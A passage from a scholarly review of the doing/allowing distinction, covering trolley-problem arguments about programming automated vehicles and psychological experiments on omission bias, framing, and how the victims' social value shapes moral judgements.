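But a consequentialist could reach the same verdict, because vehicles that ran over pedestrians whenever a passenger had a good medical reason to hurry would frighten people off the roads. The hospital case shows that a vehicle should not treat pedestrians as obstacles, but it is weaker evidence that the difference between doing and allowing harm matters in itself.

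The permission to allow harm is harder to defend for a machine than for a person. Keeling (2020), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If an automated vehicle brakes, the motorcyclist will slide into the crowd and kill them. If it accelerates into the motorcyclist, it will kill him but save the crowd. The vehicle did not create this danger, so it is in a bystander's position. Keeling thinks the vehicle is permitted to brake, because requiring it to intervene would be too demanding.

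Woollard replies by asking for whom this would be too demanding. If the vehicle is empty, no human being has to put her body at risk. The programmers have to specify some response anyway, and specifying "accelerate" does not in itself demand more of them than specifying "brake". If killing the motorcyclist were permissible, a question she sets aside, a regulator could reasonably allow on the road only vehicles programmed to do so. The requirement might still be too demanding if it exposed programmers or owners to blame for an unjust killing, or if engineers could not add the response without causing unwanted behaviour in other situations. On this view, a machine can merely let harm happen, but it has no body or life of its own that would entitle it to do so.

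The case is more complicated when the vehicle has a passenger. Suppose the vehicle could stop a crash by driving into its path, which would put the woman inside at risk. She wouldn't have to do anything during the emergency, because the vehicle would carry her with it, so her real complaint isn't that too much is required of her, though it may seem to be. It is that other people are putting her in danger by using the thing that contains her. Woollard compares this to a version of the footbridge case in which the person on the bridge is inside a large metal sphere whose weight would stop the trolley. The passenger's protection is therefore closer to a constraint against doing harm than to a permission to allow it.

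### Policies and single cases

Jaques, in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, thinks that comparing one vehicle with one human agent is a mistake. As she puts it, "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy". A response that seems acceptable in one emergency can have terrible effects when every vehicle responds that way every time, partly because people will adapt. Suppose vehicles always avoided pedestrians in the road, even by swerving onto the pavement. The pavement would then be too risky, and everyone would have reason to walk in the road. If the rule spared only people crossing legally, it would amount to a death penalty for jaywalking. A rule that favoured children over the elderly would let children dart around a supermarket car park in safety, while cars veered into older shoppers.

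Jaques adds that thinking about policies brings in options that a choice between two crashes leaves out, such as putting up guardrails, placing crossings where people need them and keeping the sightlines around them clear. For the emergencies that remain, she suggests that the right rule may involve chance, because it seems unfair to legislate winners and losers.

These are good reasons not to copy a verdict about one crash into software. But Jaques still relies on judgements about cases. She rejects the jaywalking rule because people do not deserve to die for minor wrongs, and the car park rule because old people have as much right to shop as anyone else. Without such judgements, a designer could predict a policy's effects but could not say what was wrong with it.

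The dispute is therefore about how to use cases. Lawlor compares them to laboratory experiments, not models of real life. Keeling thinks they can help us work out which features of a situation matter, even if no vehicle ever faces such a case. Kamm (2022), in *Rights and Their Limits*, considers whether the trolley problem can help to determine what rights are involved in programming self-driving cars. Paulo (2023), in *The Trolley Problem in the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that direct analogies with the switch and footbridge cases can guide our judgement in some vehicle dilemmas. *Of Trolleys and Self-Driving Cars* (2022) disagrees, arguing that our intuitions about trolley cases probably do not respond to morally relevant differences and that machine ethicists should rely on more general judgements. Jaques's judgement about jaywalkers is general in this sense, because it does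 not depend on the details of any particular crash.

Whether a vehicle should be programmed to swerve can depend on both how much worse killing is than letting die and how reliable the vehicle's sensors are. Suppose that a vehicle will swerve into one person whenever its sensors report five people ahead, and that these reports are correct with probability p. Each swerve kills one person and saves 5p people on average. If a death caused by swerving is w times as bad as a death caused by staying on course, the rule does more good than harm only if 5p > w. Someone who thinks the vehicle is like Foot's driver, who kills either way, will set w at 1 and accept the rule if the reports are right more than 20% of the time. Someone who thinks it is like a bystander, and that killing is three times as bad as letting die, will accept the rule only if they are right more than 60% of the time. Both will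 say that the vehicle should swerve if the reports are certain to be right. They could therefore agree about every trolley case with five people on one side and one on the other, but disagree about whether to install the software if its reports are right between 20% and 60% of the time. The calculation leaves out Jaques's main concern, which is how pedestrians would change their behaviour in response to the rule.

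### One emergency at three levels

Consider again the pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked truck, and suppose that the car brakes in its lane and kills her.

The obvious baseline for the software is to keep driving at the same speed, as it would have done if the pedestrian had not appeared. Compared with that baseline, braking and swerving both count as acting, and only driving on counts as an omission. But the car would hit her if it drove on, so if the car is like Foot's driver, this omission would be a killing too. The only advantage of staying in lane is that it does not endanger the people in the oncoming cars. On Hübner and White's rights reading, those people are uninvolved and the car may not swerve into them. On the claims reading, they have entered traffic just as the pedestrian has, so the car should do whatever causes the least harm.

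The designer chooses between "brake and stay in lane" and "swerve if that seems safer" long before anyone is in danger. Either choice counts as acting, because she has to write the rule or train the software to follow it, so she cannot decide between them by preferring not to act. The exception is when she takes over existing software, since leaving it alone would be an omission. But this is true whether the software stays in its lane or swerves, and it is hard to believe that the right rule depends on what her predecessor happened to write.

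A programmer's more important omissions may have nothing to do with swerving, such as never training the car to slow down beside parked trucks. Woollard cites an argument by Basl and Behrends that teaching a vehicle to respond as a person should in a trolley case could use up resources and make the system worse in other ways. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys*, by Heather Roff, similarly argues that many other design choices matter far more morally. These choices can be hard for outsiders to see, though experimenters have also asked the public to judge a vehicle's engineers.

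For the operator, the default is that the car stays in the garage. Sending it out is an act, and this car would not have hit the pedestrian if he had not sent it out. If he then learns that its sensors miss people behind trucks and does nothing, that is an omission, but he is closer to the passenger on Quinn's train than to a man watching a log roll downhill, because he set the machine going for his own purposes and could stop it. Quartz's *The problem with the trolley problem* makes the related point that a sudden brake failure excuses the trolley driver, but someone has to decide what risk of failure is acceptable in a self-driving car and when the car should pull over.

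A remote supervisor who could steer the car during the emergency would be more like Thomson's bystander. Kamm asks whether someone may redirect an unmanned missile from a large city towards a small country town, and the supervisor faces the same question on a smaller scale. The comparison is better if the person redirecting the missile has no connection to it than if he works for the people who launched it. According to Woollard, Nyholm argues that when people can still adjust a machine and switch it off, we should think of it as working under their supervision and hold them responsible for what it does.

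An operator who keeps his automated cars off the road may also be allowing harm. Hübner and White cite a survey which estimated that the critical reason for 94% of crashes in the United States lay with the driver. The survey doesn't show that automated vehicles would have avoided those crashes. But if they prevented many deaths while causing a few others, an operator would face a version of the switch case every time he decided whether to send out his fleet, even if individual crashes rarely resembled it.

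## Experiments on how people judge acts and omissions

A health official considering a vaccine that prevents many deaths but causes a few is in much the same position as the operator of an automated fleet. Some of the earliest experiments on omissions were about vaccines. In *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) asked 53 undergraduates to imagine a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that protects every child from it but kills some through side effects. The students named the highest death rate from side effects that they thought the government should tolerate in a compulsory programme.

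Anyone who simply wants the fewest deaths should accept a vaccine death rate of 9 in 10,000, but only 9% of the students went that high. Another 57% chose a figure between 1 and 8, and 23% would tolerate no deaths from the vaccine. The vaccine's price doesn't explain these answers, because raising it fivefold changed almost none of them.

The students also considered a version in which the vaccine would kill only children whom the disease would have killed anyway. The share willing to accept the maximum risk rose from 9% to 47%. Vaccinating is just as much an act in this version, so most of the reluctance cannot have been about acting itself. The students did not want to cause the death of a child who would otherwise have lived. Hübner and White would give similar special protection to people who were in no danger before a car swerved.

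A second experiment had a similar result. Students tolerated an average of about 5.5 deaths per 10,000 when the vaccine's side effects killed the children, but about 7 when the children died of flu because the vaccine had failed. Their answers differed little between deciding for their own child and voting on a law. Their tolerance fell to about 3 when they learned that a certain body chemical made some children vulnerable to the vaccine, although no test for it was available and the overall risk from the flu was unchanged.

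In these two experiments, a student who wanted to minimise deaths would answer near the top of the scale, so careless answers could only make the group look more reluctant. A later experiment by Ritov and Baron let 40 students write any number they liked. If the vaccine killed 10 children in 100,000, the flu had to kill an average of 2,584 before they would vaccinate. But on an open-ended scale, a few enormous answers can pull up the average. Connolly and Reb challenged the whole line of research in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions: Where's the "omission"? Where's the "bias"?* Real refusals are also hard to interpret. In a mail survey of 103 magazine subscribers, those who rejected the whooping cough vaccine for their children were more likely to believe that vaccinating was the more dangerous option. A parent who believes that may be wrong about the facts without having any preference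 for inaction.

### Reversing the default

Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, gave 57 students a story about John, a tennis player who is about to play Ivan Lendl in a final. John knows Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper and the club's house dressing contains it. In some endings John recommends the dressing, and in another Ivan orders it while John keeps quiet. John hopes in every ending that Ivan will get a stomach ache, but 65% of the students rated his silence as less bad than his recommendations. Only one student rated an omission as worse. In a second story, about a witness who either lies to the police or says nothing, 68% rated the silence as less bad. A later preregistered replication with 313 people found the same kind of difference when participants did not see the two versions side by side.

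Most of the students who judged John's silence less harshly also thought he had done less to cause the stomach ache, and gave this as their reason. Spranca and colleagues call the result omission bias because they assume the act and the omission are morally equivalent. Without that assumption, the result is evidence only that people judge the two differently. In two further experiments, they also reversed the default.

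One of these was a trolley case in which Sam, a mechanic alone in a switching station, sees a train rolling down a track and can switch it to another. Three men are working at the bottom of one track and two at the bottom of the other. Students ranked four endings, in which Sam either switches the train or leaves it, and it heads for either the three or the two. Of the 32 who gave usable answers, 21 thought it worse to switch the train towards the three men than to leave it on course for them, and nobody thought the reverse. They disagreed much more about the endings that put two men at risk, where 10 ranked switching higher and 9 ranked it lower.

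Nine students ranked switching the train below not switching it, whichever group the switch endangered. Only two of them would rather leave the train on course for three men than switch it towards two. If a death caused by acting is w times as bad as one that results from not acting, w must be above 1.5 for those two students.

In the other experiment, 48 students considered an infection with a 20% chance of causing brain damage and a procedure that would prevent this but had a 15% chance of causing the damage itself. They rated both options from the viewpoint of a physician, a patient and a public health official, then did so again with the percentages swapped. In most comparisons, they preferred the option with the lower risk. But they preferred doing nothing when it was riskier in 13% of comparisons, and preferred the procedure when it was riskier in only 2%. Because both versions involved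 the same pair of risks, a concern for outcomes cannot explain this difference. A rule against harming other people cannot explain it either, because the students also rated inaction more favourably when deciding for themselves as patients.

Doing nothing usually leaves things as they are, so these results might reflect a preference for the status quo. Ritov and Baron, in *Status-quo and omission biases*, used scenarios in which something will change unless somebody acts, and their participants still preferred inaction. In Baron and Ritov's *Reference points and omission bias*, participants always rated acts that led to the worse of two outcomes lower than omissions that led to it, but the gap shrank or reversed when the outcome was the better one. *The omission strategy* explains people's choices as a response to how others judge them. If others condemn a harmful omission less than a harmful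 act, a person has a reason unrelated to the victims to choose the omission.

### Separating action, intention and contact

Pushing a man off a footbridge differs from turning a trolley in several ways, so people's answers to the two standard cases cannot show which difference matters to them. For *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) wrote 18 pairs of stories, with the two stories in each pair differing in one feature. On a website, 332 visitors rated what the agent did from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory).

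Four of the stories involve a runaway boxcar and a man on a footbridge. Frank pushes the man in front of the boxcar to save five people. Evan pulls a lever that drops the man in front of it. Jeff could pull a lever to stop the man from falling but does not, so that the man's body will slow the boxcar. Dennis pulls a lever that sends the boxcar onto a side track and, as a side effect, drops the man in front of it. Evan differs from Frank only in not touching the man, from Jeff only in acting, and from Dennis only in using the man's death as a means.

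| Feature that made the harm seem worse | Mean difference in rating, averaged over six pairs | Range across the pairs | Adequate justifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting, compared with omitting | 0.89 | 0.26 to 1.69 | 81% |
| Harm as a means, compared with a side effect | 0.46 | 0.24 to 1.12 | 32% |
| Physical contact, compared with none | 0.47 | 0.10 to 1.07 | 60% |

All 18 differences went in the expected direction, and 17 were statistically significant. On average, acting had about twice the effect of either of the other features. But the size of each effect depended heavily on the story, and no pair differed by more than 1.7 points on the seven-point scale. A designer could not derive a fixed amount by which acting makes a death worse from these ratings.

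In the footbridge stories, participants rated Dennis's act 0.50 points more permissible than Evan's, and Evan's 1.07 points more permissible than Frank's. Physical contact, which philosophers have mostly considered irrelevant, thus accounts for about two thirds of the gap between Dennis and Frank, and the doctrine of double effect accounts for the remaining third.

Cushman and colleagues then showed participants some of their own pairs of ratings and asked them to justify the difference. Most could do so for acts and omissions, but for means and side effects, participants often said they were unsure, denied any moral difference, or claimed to have pressed the wrong button. Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, also found that most people made judgements that fitted double effect but could not explain them. So if a company asked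 the public which principles its vehicles should follow, people would probably say that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and say much less about means and side effects, although both distinctions affect their judgements.

Cushman and Young (2011) suggest that the three distinctions affect our moral judgements indirectly, by changing our view of what an agent caused and intended, rather than being moral rules themselves. This fits what the students said about John and the salad dressing. The hypothesis would also mean that people might judge a robot's omission differently from a person's if they saw its causal role or intentions differently.

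These studies relied mostly on English speakers in rich countries. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) collected answers to the switch, loop and footbridge cases from 70,000 people in 10 languages. On average, 81% thought the agent should sacrifice the one person in the switch case, 72% in the loop case and 51% in the footbridge case. Support for the sacrifice followed the same order in every country.

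The level of support varied much more than the order, especially in the footbridge case. Americans were far more willing than people in China or Japan to sacrifice the one person. Support was also higher in countries with high relational mobility, where people can easily find new friends and partners. Awad and colleagues suggest that people elsewhere have more to lose by expressing a view that makes them look untrustworthy. The link with relational mobility is only a cross-country correlation, and it came largely from differences among Asian countries. The participants were volunteers on a popular website, and about a third were young, college-educated men, so the national percentages do not measure national opinion. Even a universal order cannot show how much of the reluctance was about acting, because doing nothing always meant that five people died.

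### Wording, order and comparison

The same choice at the switch can be described as saving five people or as killing one. In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) gave half of their participants a "kill" wording and the other half a "save" wording of dilemmas with identical outcomes. The wording strongly influenced their answers, and people were more willing to turn the trolley when the question mentioned the lives this would save. Petrinovich had earlier varied the people on the tracks in a 1993 study.

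They found that order changed the answers in a series with only one kind of dilemma, but had no major effect in two other series. When researchers asked whether acts in 15 stories were "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy", the answers differed only slightly.

Most of these experiments compare different groups of people, so they don't show how many individuals would change their minds. If 60% approve under one wording and 50% under another, one person in ten may be sensitive to the wording, or many people may be, with changes in opposite directions that mostly cancel out. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore tested the same people under both versions of four framing effects. They concluded that their results strengthened the evidence that moral judgements are unreliable.

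Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2017), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, combined two dilemmas into a single choice. In one, flipping a switch diverts a boxcar from three workmen towards one. In the other, flipping a switch drops a large man through a trap door to stop a boxcar heading for five people. Neither agent touches the victim, so physical contact cannot explain a difference in responses. Three hundred online participants considered either one dilemma alone or both at once, with time to flip only one switch.

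| Choice | Diverting offered alone | Dropping offered alone | Both offered together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divert, saving three | 75.5% | not offered | 18.1% |
| Drop, saving five | not offered | 41% | 45% |
| Do nothing | 24.5% | 59% | 37.2% |

Part of the fall from 75.5% to 18.1% in the share of people who diverted the boxcar is expected, because some people who would divert it if that were the only option would rather drop the man. If everyone who would drop the man would also divert the boxcar when that was the only option, we should expect about 41% to drop the man, 34.5% to divert the boxcar and 24.5% to do nothing when both options are available. The actual share who diverted it was about half the expected figure, and most of the others who were expected to divert it did nothing.

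Barak-Corren and colleagues infer that people who have to compare the cases look for a principle they can state. "Save the most lives" and "do no harm" are both easy to state. Double effect is not easy to state, but it is the only principle the researchers considered that favours diverting the boxcar over both alternatives. In a later experiment, the researchers removed the option of doing nothing, and participants preferred the act that saved more lives even though they found it more unpleasant. People's answers to a trolley question therefore depend partly on what else the questionnaire includes.

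### Separating rules from reluctance

In the standard dilemma, a person may do nothing because they follow a rule against killing or because they are reluctant to act. Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues (2017), in *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas*, proposed a way to separate the two explanations. They varied whether a moral norm forbids or requires the act, and whether acting does more good than harm. To adapt the transplant case, suppose a surgeon could kill a healthy visitor, either to save five patients or only to cure somebody's headache. The norm against killing forbids both acts, but only the first does more good than harm. Suppose instead that a colleague is about to kill the visitor and the surgeon can stop her. A norm of protecting the innocent requires the surgeon to act. Stopping her does more good than harm if she is trying to cure a headache,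 but more harm than good if she is trying to save the five patients, who would then die.

The CNI model describes a person's answers to such cases with three numbers between 0 and 1:

- C is the probability that the consequences settle the answer.
- N is the probability that the norm settles it, if the consequences do not.
- I is the probability of not acting if neither settles it. A value of 0.5 means no general preference either way.

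Let R = (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) be the probability that neither the consequences nor the norm settles the answer and the person acts anyway. The probability of acting in each kind of dilemma can then be calculated from C, N and R. Suppose one person has C = 0.3, N = 0.4 and I = 0.6, so R = 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.168. The last two columns add two other people, also with C = 0.3.

| Dilemma | Probability of acting | N = 0.4, I = 0.6 | N = 0.52, I = 0.5 | N = 0, I = 0.76 |
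|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids the act, benefits exceed costs | C + R | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.468 |
| Norm forbids the act, costs exceed benefits | R | 0.168 | 0.168 | 0.168 |
| Norm requires the act, benefits exceed costs | C + (1 − C)N + R | 0.748 | 0.832 | 0.468 |
| Norm requires the act, costs exceed benefits | (1 − C)N + R | 0.448 | 0.532 | 0.168 |

In the standard dilemma, shown in the first row, all three people act 46.8% of the time. The person in the fourth column follows norms and has no preference for inaction, while the person in the last column ignores norms and is very reluctant to act, yet their rates of acting differ only when a norm requires an act.

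A researcher works backwards from the answers to find C, N and I. The difference between the first two rows gives C = 0.468 − 0.168 = 0.3. The difference between the third and first rows is (1 − C)N, so N = 0.28/0.7 = 0.4. R then gives I = 1 − 0.168/0.42 = 0.6. The difference between the last two rows must also equal C, which provides a test of the model.

The model can change how researchers interpret an experiment. Gawronski and colleagues found that keeping people busy memorising something increased their general preference for inaction, rather than making them think less about consequences. Without the model, a drop in utilitarian choices could seem to support a popular theory in psychology, which says that utilitarian choices require effortful thought while deontological choices come from quick emotional responses.

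Jonathan Baron, who co-wrote the vaccination and tennis studies, objected to the model with Geoffrey Goodwin in *Consequences, norms, and inaction* (2020). They argued that a reluctance to act cannot be clearly separated from deontological judgement, because a rule that forbids harmful acts is partly a rule about acting. They also doubted that participants understood the new dilemmas as intended. Some participants chose to kill when both the norm and the consequences counted against it, or chose not to act when both favoured acting, perhaps because they disagreed with the experimenters about what the norm or the consequences were.

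This second objection is serious because the estimate of I comes from those answers. In the worked example, the person acts 16.8% of the time when everything counts against acting, and fails to act 25.2% of the time when everything counts in favour. I is the second figure divided by the sum of the two, 0.252/0.42 = 0.6. If these answers mostly come from people who read the story differently, I measures misunderstanding rather than reluctance.

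Baron and Goodwin also questioned whether the findings would hold if the model were changed. Putting consequences before norms is one arbitrary choice in the model. If norms came first, the same four probabilities would give N = 0.28 and C ≈ 0.42 instead of N = 0.4 and C = 0.3, while I would stay at 0.6. Both versions fit the answers equally well, but this person is more sensitive to norms in the original version and to consequences in the norms-first version.

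Gawronski and colleagues replied later that year, in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*, that their critics had misunderstood central parts of the model and that its findings were robust. They have a good answer to the first objection, since a person who follows norms would act when a norm requires it, while a person who is merely reluctant to act would not. The objection that participants may misread the stories is more serious, and resolving it requires evidence about how they understand each one. Without that evidence, the model is better at showing that the standard dilemma is ambiguous than at measuring how reluctant people are to act.

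### Choices with real or simulated stakes

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested what people do, whereas all the results above are about what people say. Participants in a laboratory faced two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. They were told that a machine would give the five mice a painful but non-lethal shock after a 20-second countdown, unless they pressed a button to shock the single mouse instead. No mouse was actually shocked. Of these participants, 84% pressed the button. In a separate group who only read about the situation, 66% said they would press it.

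The participants had also answered a set of ordinary trolley-style dilemmas beforehand. Their answers did not predict who would press the button, but they did predict how much doubt and discomfort people felt about the decision. The study could easily have missed a modest relationship between the answers and the choice, because only about one participant in six refrained and a single yes-or-no choice is a poor measure of anyone's moral outlook. The result is also limited because shocking mice differs from killing people, and some participants may have suspected that the shocks were fake.

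Gold, Pulford and Colman (2015) used real money in *Do as I say, don't do as I do*. Participants could prevent a larger loss by imposing a smaller one on somebody else, and the experimenters varied how they had to do it. The method affected how people judged the act morally, but not how many of them did it. This suggests that the gap between the switch and footbridge verdicts may not predict behaviour, at least when only money is at stake.

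*Virtual Morality* (Navarrete et al., 2012) tested participants in a virtual reality trolley case, using a headset and a joystick that controlled a railway switch. Of the 147 people who had to act to save the five, 133 (about 90%) diverted the boxcar. Other participants could save the five by leaving the switch alone. People showed more physical arousal when saving the five required an act, so acting seems to have felt harder even though most people did it.

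Patil and colleagues (2014) found that people made more utilitarian choices in virtual reality dilemmas than in written ones. Francis and colleagues (2016) found the same for the footbridge case, where more participants pushed the virtual man than approved of pushing him in a written version. But all the participants knew that the victims were computer graphics, and some may have treated the task as a game.

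People sacrificed the one more often than written answers suggested, both in the mouse experiment, where the gap was 18 percentage points, and in these comparisons of virtual and written dilemmas. Questionnaires may therefore overstate how often people would refuse to act. They are even less reliable for predicting what a particular person would do, and nobody has tested them where human lives were really at stake.

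## Variants in which the people on the tracks differ in social value

In most of the experiments so far, the potential victims were anonymous, so participants knew little except how many would die and how. The people in a real accident are old or young, relatives or strangers, careful or reckless. Researchers add such details to find out which ones change people's choices, and how strong the reluctance to act is by comparison.

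Studies that vary the social value of the people on the tracks usually vary only the person on the side track, so they can't compare sparing someone by acting with sparing them by not acting. *Evolution and the Trolley Problem* (2010) describes two such studies, with 652 and 956 participants. The person on the side track was 2, 20, 45 or 70 years old, and was a stranger, a relative or the participant's partner. People were less willing to sacrifice this person for the five if he or she was young, a relative or their current partner. Since the toddler and the 70-year-old stood in the same place, the results do show that age matters. But the toddler was always safe unless the participant acted, so participants spared her by leaving the switch alone. The results therefore can't show how much of the sparing was due to her age and how much to a reluctance to act, or whether people would have acted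 to rescue her.

### Swapping the people on the tracks

An experimenter can separate the influence of social value from the influence of having to act by using paired framing, which puts one person on each track and swaps their places in a second version. In an invented example, the trolley is first heading for a doctor, and a switch would divert it towards a shop assistant. In the second version, it is heading for the shop assistant, and the switch would divert it towards the doctor. In this example, 70% of participants spare the doctor when that requires diverting the trolley, and 80% do so when it requires doing nothing.

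Let s be the pull of social value and a the pull of not acting, both in percentage points above an even split:

- Sparing the doctor by diverting the trolley: 50 + s − a = 70
- Sparing the doctor by doing nothing: 50 + s + a = 80

The two results average 75%, so s = 25. Half the difference between them is 5 points, so a = 5. An experimenter who ran only the second version would have attributed all 30 points to the doctor's social value.

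This calculation assumes that the two effects are additive, so that not acting is worth the same 5 points whoever is on the tracks, and the doctor's social value is worth the same 25 points whether or not sparing her requires an act. Kagan criticised Rachels for making the same kind of assumption about moral reasons. Additivity cannot hold for every pair of people, because if an average of 98% spared a child rather than a murderer, a 5-point effect of not acting would put one of the two results at 103%.

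The same percentages could also come from very different groups of people. Everyone might feel both pulls, or 70% might always spare the doctor, 20% always spare the shop assistant, and 10% never touch the switch. In the second case, the pull of not acting would come entirely from that 10%. An experimenter would have to give both versions to the same people to distinguish these possibilities.

People who never touch the switch may be following a rule against killing anyone. A reversed footbridge case in *Beyond Trolleyology* could help to identify those who are, as could the CNI model's dilemmas in which a norm requires an act. In the reversed case, a man is about to fall in front of the trolley, and his body would stop it and save the five. The agent can grab his arm to keep him from falling.

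*Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations* reports experiments in which the more highly valued person was sometimes in danger by default and sometimes safe. In the first, 35 participants at the University of York each made 120 choices. For each choice, they read that one person was about to die and that they could save that person only by causing another's death. A computer drew both people at random from 23 social roles, including a judge, a nun, a homeless adult, a thief and a terrorist. American students had already rated how much they valued each role relative to a chimpanzee worth 1,000 points.

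The researchers modelled each choice as a random walk between two boundaries, "do something" and "do nothing". At every step, the model draws one value for each person from the American ratings, and the walk moves towards the choice that saves whoever has the higher value. The walk ends when it reaches a boundary. They started the walk closer to "do nothing" to represent a preference for not acting.

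The American ratings predicted the British choices well, and the best fit started the walk 10% of the way from the midpoint to "do nothing". In a second British experiment, with groups in place of individuals, the best fit had no such shift. In a third, with Chinese students, the shift was 57%. The model accounted for 93% of the variation in the Chinese results with the shift and about a third without it. These were student samples, and social value can easily dominate when the list of roles includes terrorists and rapists. Still, the students in the three countries seem to have ranked the roles similarly, while their reluctance to act differed greatly, so a designer could not assume that reluctance measured in Britain would be the same in China.

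Cohen and Quinlan, in *Why moral judgments change across variations of trolley-like problems*, explain the model with a footrace. The person in danger races the bystander, each at a speed that matches his value, and the loser dies. A preference for not acting gives every bystander the same head start. A head start of ten metres often decides a race between equals but rarely one between a sprinter and a toddler. So even if people's reluctance to act is constant, it will change the percentages most when the two people are close in value. The 5 points from the doctor's case would therefore not carry over to other pairs.

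### Which features change the answers most

Petrinovich, O'Neill and Jorgensen (1993), in *An empirical study of moral intuitions*, gave university students a questionnaire about two moral dilemmas and compared the influence of many features at once. The strongest influences were whether a potential victim was human or animal, whether he was a Nazi, and whether he was related to the participant. The number of people at risk had less influence. Whether the choice required acting and whether a potential victim belonged to an elite had significant but weak influences.

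The ranking depends partly on the contrasts the researchers chose. Most people see a much bigger difference between a Nazi and an ordinary person than between a member of an elite and an ordinary person, so the first contrast was likely to have more effect. The result also doesn't show that people hardly care about the difference between acting and not acting. In the experiments by Cushman and colleagues, which did not vary social value, acting affected the ratings more than physical contact or the use of a death as a means. A preference that matters when the potential victims are alike can have little influence when one of them is a Nazi. A table in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) shows that the Moral Machine, a mass online survey about automated vehicles, also has separate factors for social status and inaction.

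Kinship has a large effect in other studies too. In *Latent Fairness in Adults' Relationship-Based Moral Judgments*, people resisted harming a relative more than any other victim and were most willing to harm a criminal, in both the switch and footbridge cases. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, 240 people considered 24 dilemmas, with some saying whether an act was acceptable and others saying whether they would do it. Closeness to the victim had more influence on what people said they would do than on what they called acceptable. Some people apparently expect to favour their families without thinking that their relatives matter more morally.

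Stereotypes also influence these judgements. In *On the wrong side of the trolley track*, Cikara, Farnsworth and colleagues (2010) scanned participants' brains while they judged a dilemma in which someone kills one person to save five, and varied the social groups involved. Participants found it most acceptable to save members of their own group whom they saw as warm and competent, such as Americans. They found it least acceptable to save homeless people, who are stereotyped as neither, and most acceptable to sacrifice them. Reluctance to act cannot explain this, because saving the five required the same act whoever they were.

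In a later experiment, reported in *Using conflict negativity to index psychological tension between impartiality and status-upholding principles* (2021), the status of the victim and of the people saved affected neither what participants chose nor how quickly they chose it. The researchers also measured a pattern of brain activity that they interpret as a sign of inner conflict. It was stronger when participants considered killing a high-status person to save low-status people than in the opposite case, mainly among those who believed that some rules must never be broken. The experiment may have been too small to detect a modest effect on choices. The contrast between high and low status is also milder than the one between Americans and homeless people, and the weak effect of elite status in 1993 suggests that people react more to groups they despise than to groups they admire.

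### Preferences that people disown

Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009), in *The motivated use of moral principles*, began by asking 238 California students which facts about a victim should affect whether it is right to harm him for a greater good. Only 13% thought race should count, and 13% thought nationality should. But 49% would count the victim's health, 54% his social distance from the person judging, and 62% his age.

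In the first experiment, 88 students read a footbridge case in which someone throws a large man in front of a trolley to save a hundred people on a bus. For half of the students, the man was called Tyrone Payton and the passengers belonged to the New York Philharmonic, while for the other half he was called Chip Ellsworth III and the passengers belonged to the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. Uhlmann and colleagues expected students to assume that Tyrone was black and Chip white. Liberals who read about Chip were more willing to endorse the sacrifice than liberals who read about Tyrone, and more willing to agree with general statements such as that it is sometimes necessary to let an innocent person die to save a larger number. More conservative students showed no reliable difference.

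In a second experiment, 176 people considered a case about an overcrowded lifeboat in which only the injured man's name varied, and the result was the same. The researchers asked some of these participants whether they would have answered differently if the man had been of another race, and 92% said no.

Another 38 students judged both versions of the trolley case. Liberals who read about Tyrone first were less willing to accept the sacrifice than those who read about Chip first, but almost everyone judged the second case the same way as the first (the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.98). Every student wrote that race should not count. So the liberals were probably not applying a considered view that black lives deserve extra protection, since they could have applied it when they saw the two cases one after the other.

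Conservatives were similarly inconsistent in a story about a military attack that would kill civilians as a side effect. They accepted the attack more readily when the civilians were Iraqi than when they were American, while liberals showed no reliable difference. All these experiments had small samples and several results barely reached statistical significance, so the size of the effects is uncertain. But if the pattern is real, a designer can't find out whether people's judgements depend on race by asking them or by showing them both versions together.

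### Guilty victims and animals

Many people are willing to defend guilt as a relevant personal feature. Conway, Dawtry and colleagues, in *Is It Fair to Kill a One to Save Five?*, tested its effect in four studies with 1,116 people in total. In one story, a firefighter can save five people only by smashing a wall, which will trap another person in the burning building. Some participants read that this person had started the fire for fun, and others read nothing about who started it.

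Each story also had a version in which the five risked injury rather than death. Comparing the two versions gives a utilitarian score, for sensitivity to outcomes, and a deontological score, for refusing to do harm whatever the outcome. Suppose a hypothetical participant refuses to harm the one person in 90% of cases when the harm would only prevent injuries, and in 45% when it would prevent deaths. The utilitarian score is the difference, 0.45. The deontological score is the rate of refusal when outcomes do not settle the choice, which is the refusal rate in the death version divided by one minus the utilitarian score, or 0.45/(1 − 0.45) ≈ 0.82. If guilty victims reduced the two refusal rates to 80% and 35%, the utilitarian score would stay at 0.45 but the deontological score would fall to 0.35/0.55 ≈ 0.64.

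In all four studies, Conway and colleagues found that people rejected harm less firmly when the victim was guilty, but were no more or less sensitive to how much good the harm would do. In three of the studies, the guilty person had knowingly put the group in danger, and the deontological score, which measures how firmly people reject harm, fell by about 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations.

The remaining study described people who had nothing to do with the danger but had behaved well or badly elsewhere. One stole cash from his sick grandmother's purse while she slept, and another secretly put money into it. Responses to the good and bad characters differed by about 0.8 standard deviations, the largest difference in the four studies. This shows that people's tolerance for killing a "guilty" victim extends to victims who did not cause the emergency. It doesn't prove that character matters more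 to people than responsibility for the danger, because this study compared bad people with admirable ones, while the others compared culprits with ordinary bystanders.

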